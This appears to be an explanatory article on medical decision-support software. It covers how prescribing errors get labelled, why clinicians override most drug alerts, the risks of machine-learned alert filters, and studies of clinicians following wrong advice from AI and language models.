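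Suppose that patients with failing kidneys should get half the usual dose of some drug, but 60% of such patients at one hospital get the full dose by mistake. The Pittsburgh system's formula, one minus the estimated probability, would give the full dose a score of 0.4 and the correct half dose 0.6. Neither score would trigger an alert at a sensible threshold, so the system would miss the mistake every time. A threshold between the two scores would flag only the correct dose. Suppose also that a patient with a rare disease gets the right drug for it, which only one in 200 apparently similar patients receive. That order would score 0.995 and probably trigger an alert. A pharmacist's label could correct both results, provided that the pharmacist knew the right treatment even where it differed from the hospital's usual practice.

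The difference between unusual and wrong also matters when researchers use an outlier detector to study the causes of errors. At Sheba, Leviatan and colleagues compared the errors of 1,066 doctors with their workload, successive shifts and experience. They counted any order that MedAware flagged as soon as the doctor entered it as an error. Nobody reviewed the flagged orders for the study, and the analysis treated every other order as correct. Leviatan and colleagues defend this choice by citing earlier evaluations in which more than 80% of the system's alerts were accurate. They also argue that software applies the same standard to every doctor, whereas pharmacists vary. This consistency is an advantage over incident reports, but the software can still be wrong more often about some doctors than about others.

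The software flagged 0.37% of a doctor's first five prescriptions of a drug and 0.13% of those after the fortieth. Doctors probably improve with practice, but a doctor who seldom prescribes a drug may also be more likely to use it in an unusual patient, and the software might flag that order even if it was correct.

In its most striking result, the study reports that doctors were 8.2 times more likely to err on busy shifts, but most of that difference could arise because they wrote more prescriptions, even if they were just as careful. The reported rates, 5.19% for busy shifts and 0.63% for others, must be percentages of shifts, because the software flagged only 0.23% of orders. A busy shift had more than 13 prescriptions, and the median shift had three. If the software flagged 0.23% of orders however busy the shift was, about 4.5% of shifts with 20 prescriptions would contain a flag, compared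 with 0.7% of shifts with three. In the study's own regression, which also accounted for experience and successive shifts, a busy shift raised the rate of flags by 39%.

### Tests that nobody ordered

Records of illness have similar gaps, because a laboratory result exists only if a clinician asked for it. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients at two large Boston hospitals to predict who would be alive three years later. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, whether a clinician ordered the test was associated with survival, regardless of the result. For 118 of the 174 tests where they could compare timing with results, the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test predicted survival better than the result did.

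White blood cell counts, which doctors use partly to look for infection, show why. Agniel and colleagues found that 85.4% of patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. survived, compared with 93.0% of patients with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with a high count at that time. Doctors rarely order a blood test at 4 a.m. unless they are already worried about the patient.

A model trained on such records can therefore score well by detecting doctors' worries. This may be useful for some purposes, but an early-warning system is supposed to identify patients nobody is worried about yet. Such records can also mislead researchers. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes an apparent daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients, which later work traced at least partly to more frequent testing of the sicker ones. Excluding patients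 with sparse records makes the problem worse. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues found that surgical patients with severe, life-threatening illness had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy ones, so a study that requires plenty of data will mostly select sick people.

The labels suffer too. Many developers count a patient who never had the relevant test as not having the disease. Let *y* be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and let *t* be 1 if a doctor ordered the test. If the test is accurate, the label is

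$$\tilde{y}=t\times y$$

so a sick patient whom nobody tested gets the same label as a healthy one. Many definitions of sepsis work this way, because they require laboratory results. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, use the term "disparate censorship" for cases where doctors test one group of patients at a different rate from another. The decision to test plays much the same part here as noticing an error does on a ward.

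Testing one group less than another is not always harmful, since doctors may do so because that group is healthier. The greater concern is undertesting, where doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk. Chang and colleagues used theory and simulations to study when undertesting makes a model less accurate for one group than for another. If the groups are otherwise alike, undertesting one of them doesn't create a gap in accuracy, although the model may underestimate the risk for everyone. If one group has a higher risk, undertesting that group does create a gap. Undertesting the lower-risk group had little effect in the simulations, with a difference in AUC of at most 0.01, because that group had few cases to miss. A gap can also arise if a disease looks different in the two groups, as heart attacks sometimes do in women and men, and doctors decide whom to test by the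 signs typical of one group.

Chang and colleagues also looked for disparate censorship in the widely used records from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Black patients were less likely than White patients to get blood counts, blood cultures, chest X-rays and several other common tests. The comparison did not match patients by risk, so it does not prove undertesting. But a model trained on these records might give any undertested patients scores that are too low, which could discourage doctors from testing them in future.

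*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the absence of a test can matter. The team used 78,475 past visits to simulate an update to a model that predicts which emergency patients will be admitted to hospital. The update added any laboratory results available three hours after arrival. The 20% of patients with the highest scores then included 38.4% of all those later admitted, compared with 35.9% when the team retrained the model without laboratory results. But among admitted patients who had no results yet, the share in the top 20% fell from 18.8% to 4.2%. The model had correctly learned that untested patients are usually less ill, and its predictions for them became better calibrated. However, the sick patients among them fell in the ranking behind patients who had laboratory results.

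The same thing happened with data from a second hospital. Siddappa and colleagues fixed most of the problem by giving patients without results a separate, lower threshold. That brought the figure for untested patients back to 18.7%, and the list still included 38.1% of all admitted patients.

### What imperfect labels are good for

Incomplete labels can still be good enough for comparisons. If two wards each recorded 25% of their errors, their records would correctly show which ward had the higher error rate, although both recorded rates would be a quarter of the true ones. The same applies to one hospital before and after a change, as long as staff keep noticing about the same share of errors. Adelman describes how researchers used cancelled and re-entered orders to test whether more distinctive temporary names for newborn babies reduced mix-ups in intensive care. These orders fell significantly,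 and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, now requires distinct methods of identifying newborns. The orders surely missed some mix-ups, but this would have biased the comparison only if the share missed had changed along with the names.

Combining sources also helps, because they miss different things. Pharmacists catch many wrong doses, and cancelled orders reveal prescriptions and tests ordered for the wrong patient. Measurements can fill in missing diagnoses. *Temporal relationship of computed and structured diagnoses in electronic health record data* reports that 39.8% of patients whose repeated readings showed high blood pressure had no recorded diagnosis of it. Interviewing staff takes less work than reviewing records. In *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)*, interviews about a hospital's prescribing software brought up the same types of error as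 a record review, though interviews cannot show how often those errors occur.

A hospital can find out how much the labels miss by reviewing a random sample of orders, including those that nobody questioned. If reviewers checked 2,000 orders from each of the two wards in the example, they would expect to find about 20 errors on each. Those counts would be enough to rule out a fourfold difference between the wards, but not a small one.

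The hospital can then correct for the missing labels by weighting. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, tested a method that counts each labelled case as 1/*p* cases, where *p* is the probability that such a case gets a label. Each recorded error would count as 1/0.4, or 2.5 errors, on the candid ward and as 1/0.1, or 10, on the other, so each ward's total comes to 50. In one simulation, labels were more common for patients whose outcome was hard to predict, and the model's sensitivity appeared to be 0.63 when it was 0.75. When labels were more common for patients whose outcome was easy to predict, it appeared to be 0.85. Weighting recovered the true figure in both cases.

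Corbin and colleagues knew the right probabilities because they had set them. A hospital has to estimate them, and they may depend on things the records don't contain, such as how busy the ward was or who was on duty. Weighting also cannot recover a type of error that never gets a label. Staff at the children's hospitals reported none of the 2,883 drug administration errors that observers saw, so there were no reports to weight.

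## Why do clinicians override most alerts, and can software filter them safely?

Serious errors are rare, so even a fairly accurate system produces mostly false alerts. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 drug orders contain a serious error, and that the system has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 90 of the 100 errors, but also 990 of the 9,900 sound orders. If *p* is the share of orders with an error, the positive predictive value (PPV) is

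$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p+\text{false positive rate}\times(1-p)}=\frac{90}{90+990}\approx 8\%$$

Higher sensitivity would hardly help, because even if the system caught all 100 errors, only about 9% of its alerts would be correct. To make half of the alerts correct at the original sensitivity, developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 10% to 0.9%.

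A clinician who accepted every true alert and dismissed every false one would override 92% of this system's alerts. Many hospitals report similar override rates.

### Override rates by type of alert

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In most of the studies, reviewers also judged whether the overrides were appropriate. The table gives the lowest and highest results for each type of alert, taken from the review's list of individual studies, which differs in places from the ranges in its abstract.

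| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Recent studies still find very high override rates. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that clinicians at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. The software there produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Reviewers at these hospitals found inappropriate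 overrides most often among allergy alerts, whereas the studies in Poly's review mostly found allergy overrides appropriate.

Clinicians may override alerts less often when the alerts have a narrower purpose. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes make them break down certain drugs slowly. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 such alerts. The rate was 60% when the patient had taken this kind of painkiller before and 4% when the patient had not.

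### What an override can mean

An override rate alone does not measure alert fatigue or harm. In one of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts, 79% of alerts about the patient's age and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 39% of the age overrides and 12% of the kidney overrides.

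Clinicians may also override an alert and still act on it. One of the most common reasons they gave in the reviewed studies was "will monitor". For example, a doctor may prescribe two interacting drugs despite the alert but order extra blood tests. Other overrides result from faulty design. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check a new patient's home medicines, which appears if the doctor opens the form before the pharmacist has finished with it.

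The computer's log can also be wrong about whether doctors accepted an alert. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the records behind 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department, all from 20 types that doctors often overrode. According to the log, doctors had accepted 182 of these alerts by withdrawing the order. But in at least 155 of those cases, they placed the same order again within 48 hours. Counting these as overrides brings the override rate to 92.9%.

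Only 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically appropriate, close to the 8% in the example above. The reviewers judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate, but almost all of those responses were dismissals of inappropriate alerts. Doctors overrode 15 of the 28 appropriate alerts.

Some overrides put patients at risk. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports on 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts by the 62 primary-care clinicians who overrode them most often. Reviewers judged 158 of these overrides inappropriate. In 34 of those cases, the drug combination could have caused serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction, and in 26 it could have damaged the heart. Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, searched a Japanese national database for incidents from 2019 to 2021 that involved medication alerts and found 66 reports.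 In 13 of these, somebody had bypassed an alert.

### Too many alerts, or too many bad ones?

Takizawa and colleagues also surveyed doctors and dentists at a Japanese university hospital about alert fatigue. Of the 150 respondents who prescribed drugs, 76% found alerts useful, 81% thought there were too many and 55% sometimes dismissed them without reading them. Only a quarter of those invited replied, and people who dislike alerts may have been more likely to reply.

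The two main explanations for alert fatigue are overload and learned distrust. With overload, a clinician who faces eight alerts in one visit doesn't have time to read them all, however good they are. With learned distrust, a clinician stops reading an alert after finding it wrong many times, even if it is the only one that day.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues looked for signs of alert fatigue in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, 2017). The data included about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder, which is consistent with overload. The number of patients and visits made no difference, so general busyness doesn't seem to be the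 cause.

About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders were repeats for the same patient within a year, and acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in that share. Ancker and colleagues classify this as overload because dismissing repeats still takes effort. The pattern is equally consistent with distrust, since a repeat rarely contains anything new.

The team also tested whether clinicians get used to an alert. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one of six new reminders, the one for flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. However, six reminders is a small sample, and the paper cites an earlier study in which responses to alerts about a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The drug alerts revealed little about any of these questions, because clinicians accepted fewer than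 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall further.

Ancker and colleagues only observed clinicians, so other differences between the clinicians could explain some of the results. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which is hard to reconcile with simple overload. A randomised trial that Ancker and colleagues cite gives stronger support for overload, though in a different setting. Participants received public health messages by email, fax or text, and each extra message per week cut their odds of remembering the content by 41%.

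Much of the evidence for distrust comes from research on alarms, which shows that people respond less when many alarms are false. These findings may not fully apply to software alerts. Xie, Liu and He (2026) argue in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* that bedside alarms and software alerts should be treated separately because they have different sources and call for different responses. There is some evidence from alerts themselves. When a children's hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, the share that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%, but this could have happened without any change in their attention. For example, if pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 of those 93, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%.

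*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a better sign that relevance matters. In April 2024, pharmacists at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital revised the rule on children's doses of a nasal spray. Prescriptions flagged for this reason rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. Despite the increase, doctors did not go ahead with 85% of the spray prescriptions flagged that year, compared with 33% of all flagged prescriptions. The wrong dose was presumably easy to recognise and correct, but some of the difference may be due to the system's stronger alerts, which require doctors to change the prescription or give a reason.

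Clinicians can also distrust alerts completely. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one clinician said the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

Both explanations are probably partly right, but they favour different remedies. Removing almost any alerts will help if the problem is volume, but if the problem is distrust, a hospital has to remove the bad alerts and keep the good ones. A filter that could tell good alerts from bad ones would help in either case.

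### Filters that learn from overrides

A learned filter sits between the decision-support system and the clinician. It is trained on past alerts, each labelled as accepted or overridden. The filter uses the drug, patient, clinician and alert type to estimate the probability that the clinician will accept a new alert. If that probability is below a threshold, the software suppresses the alert. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) describes a model developed to predict doctors' responses in this way, using 6,453 prescriptions from Taiwan.

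*The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger test on 3.5 million American alerts. The researchers set the threshold to keep at least 99% of the alerts that clinicians had accepted. The best of five methods removed 54% of all alerts, and the weakest removed 14%. But the target covered only accepted alerts, so if clinicians had overridden an alert about a real error, the filter could suppress similar alerts and still meet the target.

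Graafsma and colleagues found ten studies that used AI to improve hospital medication alerts, with reported reductions in alerts ranging from 14% to 90%. The tools differed in approach. Only two of the studies predicted clinicians' responses, and most of the others looked for errors directly. The 90% reduction comes from a Korean children's service, where an error-detection system cut alerts from 1,613 a month to 158. Only that system and MedAware, which also produces few alerts, were in live use. Nobody had tested any of the ten in a second hospital.

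Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, used clinicians' past responses to filter a live reminder to offer patients the shingles vaccine at a large New York health system. Clinicians' response rates ranged from 0 to 92%, so the team gave the model each clinician's own history. In a simulation on old data, clinicians had ignored 99.77% of the reminders that the model ranked in the bottom half. The team therefore set the threshold to suppress about half of all reminders, and retrained the model every day.

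The team switched the filter on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks. It suppressed 44% of reminders. Clinicians ordered an average of 326 shingles vaccines a week with the filter on and 331 with it off, a difference that chance could easily explain. But three weeks of each was too short to rule out a modest drop in orders. Suppressing a vaccine reminder is also less risky than suppressing a drug alert, because the clinician can usually offer the vaccine at a later visit.

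### How a filter copies careless overrides

A filter trained on overrides works well only if clinicians had good reasons for them. The painkiller overrides look promising because they were far more common when the patient had taken a similar drug before. A filter could learn something useful from those decisions.

Clinicians at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when the record showed no earlier dose. Even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, they overrode 98.5%. Doctors there told Masud and colleagues that clinicians often expect an alert to be false and pick a meaningless reason to dismiss it. The same alert fatigue that makes filters more attractive therefore makes these responses less reliable as training labels. A filter trained on them would learn to suppress almost everything, including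 warnings about drugs that could kill the patient.

As a hypothetical example of what could happen next, suppose that the 1,080 alerts at the start of this section fall into two groups, and that clinicians accept only alerts about real errors.

| | Alerts | Real errors | Accepted | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney-dose alerts | 400 | 30 | 4 | 99% |
| Other alerts | 680 | 60 | 51 | 92.5% |
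| Total | 1,080 | 90 | 55 | 94.9% |

Tired clinicians have been dismissing almost all kidney-dose alerts, including 26 of the 30 that were right. The filter learns from these dismissals and suppresses the whole group. Alerts fall by 37%, and the share that clinicians accept rises from 5.1% to 7.5%. A hospital that tracked only these two figures would consider the filter a success, even though clinicians now correct 51 errors instead of 55.

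The mistake is also hard to undo. The next version of the filter learns from a log that contains no kidney-dose alerts, because nobody saw any. If the hospital improved the wording of those alerts, or trained its doctors to take them seriously, the log would not show the benefit. In general, the data can provide an estimate of

$$P(\text{accepted}\mid \text{alert type},\ \text{shown})$$

but there is nothing to estimate it from once the filter has stopped showing alerts of that type. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure responses to the reminders their filter suppressed. Because that filter uses each clinician's history, it also tends to take reminders away from the clinicians who ignore them most, whose patients may be the likeliest to miss a vaccine. This is a special case of a feedback loop, in which the filter decides which of its own mistakes can enter the record.

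Even a simple rule that suppresses repeat alerts can leave a careless override uncorrected. Ancker and colleagues found that when clinicians overrode a drug alert the first time, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient that year. Suppressing the repeats would therefore probably change very few decisions, but it would also remove reminders that could help clinicians notice a mistaken first override.

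### Recorded tolerance

Software can avoid copying clinicians' habits by filtering alerts based on what happened to the patient. If a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy has since taken amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, without trouble, a warning about amoxicillin is probably unnecessary. Elkhalifa, Devey and colleagues write in *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) that about 10% of hospital inpatients have a penicillin allergy on record, and that fewer than one in ten of those records reflects a real, clinically significant allergy.

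Masud and colleagues estimated how many alerts such a rule could remove. In 70% of the Alabama alerts, the patient had received the same drug before. In 52%, the patient had received it with the allergy already on record. The researchers suggest that the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts, but they did not test a filter.

The lower figure is much easier to defend. In the 18% of alerts that make up the difference, the record showed doses only from before the allergy entry, and one of those doses may have caused the reaction that led to the entry. Even the 52% calls for caution, because the study checked whether patients received the drug, not how they fared afterwards. If clinicians override allergy alerts out of habit, an earlier dose may reflect an earlier careless override. A safer rule would require some evidence that the patient took the drug without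 a reaction.

Elkhalifa and colleagues also discuss software that suggests a correction to the allergy record itself after a patient has tolerated the drug. Correcting the record would stop the false alert and could spare the patient second-choice antibiotics. But they want a clinician to approve any change a language model proposes, since a wrong correction could remove the warning for a patient who really is allergic.

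### Expert review, protected alerts and random checks

Hospitals can also ask experts which alerts are worth showing. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* describes a review that proposed 14 ways to refine alerts and advised turning off four others. Together, these changes would remove 32% of the irrelevant alerts. Expert labels are better than raw overrides, but expensive and imperfect. The reviewers in Seoul agreed only moderately on whether an alert was relevant (kappa 0.47) and less on whether the doctor had responded well (kappa 0.28). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

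The strongest evidence on safety comes from a randomised trial of alerts filtered by experts. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan for the trial, in which Dutch intensive care units switched at different times to a smaller set of alerts, covering only interactions that matter in intensive care. Graafsma and colleagues report that the number of high-risk drug combinations fell by 12%. So fewer alerts can make prescribing safer, at least when experts choose which to keep. The trial did not test a learned filter, and a risky combination does not always harm the patient.

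Removing an alert that looks useless can still change what doctors do. Takizawa and colleagues' hospital removed two unpopular types of alert, which had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month. One type warned that the hospital would be paid less for a prescription with seven or more drugs, under a government measure to discourage excessive prescribing. In the paper's analysis, the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, although the abstract reports no significant change in prescribing. The researchers saw no resulting harm to patients.

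Another safeguard is to protect the most serious alerts from any filter. In the Shanghai system's three levels, doctors can ignore a reminder, must change the prescription or give a reason after a warning, and must change it after a mandatory alert. According to Tang and colleagues, 1% of prescriptions with a reminder were stopped, compared with 54% of those with a warning and 97% of those with a mandatory alert. Stronger alerts therefore change behaviour, but these figures don't measure whether the changes were right, so hospitals need to be sure of a rule before making it mandatory. *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* (Abu Esba, Al Moaiseib and colleagues, 2024) describes a system upgrade for severe allergies in Saudi Arabia. Protecting such alerts need not add much to the total. In Alabama, only about 8,100 of the 101,492 allergy alerts were for potentially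 life-threatening reactions.

Protected classes cover only the dangers someone anticipated. To find other mistakes, the software could show a small random share of the alerts it would otherwise suppress. The alternate weeks in Chen and colleagues' pilot did something similar, since clinicians saw all the reminders whenever the filter was off. If the software showed 5% of suppressed alerts, each response to one could count 20 times in training to make up for the alerts that stayed hidden.

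Random display restores the missing responses, but it doesn't make clinicians respond more carefully. Suppose a hospital with a million orders a year had the same pattern as in the example. Its filter would suppress 40,000 kidney-dose alerts, and random display would show 2,000 of them. About 150 of those would concern real errors, but clinicians with the same habits would accept only 20 of the 2,000. The override rate would again be 99%, so the filter would appear to be right. A pharmacist who reviewed a random 200 of the suppressed alerts would expect to find 15 real errors, almost as many as the 18 in every 200 alerts that the filter still shows.

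## When do clinicians follow wrong advice?

Clinicians can also trust software too much. This tendency, called automation bias, leads them to follow a system's advice, or rely on its lack of a warning, when their own judgement would have been better. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. Clinicians make errors of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation, such as by withholding a safe drug because of a false alert, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag.

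The same doctor can ignore a system's alerts and rely too heavily on the absence of an alert. In the earlier example of 10,000 drug orders, the software flagged 1,080, and only 90 of those alerts (8%) were correct. Of the 8,920 orders it didn't flag, just 10 (0.1%) contained a serious error. A doctor who uses this software for a year will learn that alerts are usually wrong and that orders without one are usually fine. Both beliefs are true on average, but they lead the doctor to dismiss some of the 90 correct alerts and to stop looking for the 10 missed errors.

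Both habits save time. A check is worth making only if

$$q\times L>c$$

where *q* is the chance that the doctor's habitual response is wrong, *L* is the harm a check would prevent, and *c* is the cost of checking. For a doctor who habitually dismisses alerts, *q* is the 8% of alerts that are correct. For a doctor who habitually accepts a diagnostic model's answers, *q* is the model's error rate. A more accurate model makes fewer errors, but it also gives doctors less reason to check, so they may be less likely to catch each error that remains.

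### Proposed causes

Limited attention is one likely cause. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research from aviation, medicine and the military. They concluded that people who rely too much on a machine are attending to something else, and skip checks most often when their mental workload is high. But Lyell and colleagues point to experiments in which some people followed wrong advice even after looking at all the information they needed to reject it. Those people seem to have deferred to the machine, or to have looked at the evidence without taking it in.

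*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with advice, the experts moved to the AI's side of a 25% cut-off 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change that percentage, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate. The 7% understates how often experts gave way when the AI was wrong, because the 560 assessments include those in which it was right.

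People may also check a system's advice less carefully after it has been right many times. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Since every radiologist saw the initial run of correct suggestions, the experiment cannot show how much it contributed to their errors.

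### Experiments with alerts and X-rays

Lyell and colleagues were the first to test for automation bias in electronic prescribing. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe a list of drugs for each of nine invented patients. One drug on each list was dangerous for that patient. The software made no checks for three patients, correctly flagged the dangerous drug for another three, and missed it for the last three, flagging a safe drug instead. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and told them to always check the system's built-in drug reference.

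The table gives the share of cases in which students made each error.

| | No checks | Correct software | Faulty software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Faulty software was much worse than none. Interruptions and longer drug lists made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the common view that automation bias arises only when people are doing several tasks at once.

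An imperfect system can still help overall, because correct software prevented more missed errors than faulty software added. If software flags a share *s* of dangerous drugs and its users behave like these students, they will miss

$$0.083\,s+0.778\,(1-s)$$

of the dangerous drugs. This is less than the 49.1% they missed without software only if *s* is above about 41%. MedAware may catch a much smaller share of errors than that. However, doctors who seldom see an alert may not expect the software to catch everything, so they may rely on its silence less than the students did. The experiment probably also exaggerates the effect of silence, because the faulty software always raised a false alert as well. Some students may have stopped looking once they had dealt with what seemed to be the problem.

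Clinicians make similar errors with real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

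Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how systematically wrong AI predictions affect clinicians' diagnoses. They showed 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while those from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that one of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that accuracy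 fell mainly because clinicians diagnosed conditions that the patients did not have.

About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map of the parts of the X-ray the model had used. For the biased models, the maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Jabbour told MDedge that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions. But clinicians who saw the maps were still 9.1 points less accurate with the biased models than at baseline. This was 2.3 points better than the group without maps, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

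### Wrong answers from language models

A language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that tested whether AI-trained doctors could resist such arguments. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

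Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the difference on the other three would be about 28 points. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial does not show whether doctors given the flawed recommendations would have done better alone.

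Other trials used mistakes that the models made on their own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They then saw a sourced answer from CORA, a system built on Llama-4 Scout, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

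Most of that gain came from CORA being right more often than the physicians. In 171 decisions the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and in 48 the reverse was true. The physicians adopted CORA's right answers in 64% of the 171 and gave up their own right answers in 35% of the 48. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but a less accurate system would have given them fewer chances to correct their mistakes and more chances to be misled.

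A hard case can lead a doctor and a model to the same wrong diagnosis even if the doctor never sees the model's suggestion. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, estimated how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions during every consultation, but the doctors saw them only in a randomly chosen set. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see it and 38.8% where the doctor could not. Much of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway. The remaining difference suggests over-reliance, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

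The assistant still helped overall. The share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, found much less harm. Their 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, worked on difficult written cases. Those in the AI group gave their own diagnoses first, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. Their final top three diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But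 the whole AI group would be expected to give about 69 right first answers, so that total probably includes many cases in which GPT-5 was also right. If so, participants who were right at first gave in to wrong suggestions more often than one time in 69.

Evidence from real clinics is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether a computer could distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. The computer did little better than chance, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the test could easily miss cases where a physician occasionally followed a wrong suggestion.

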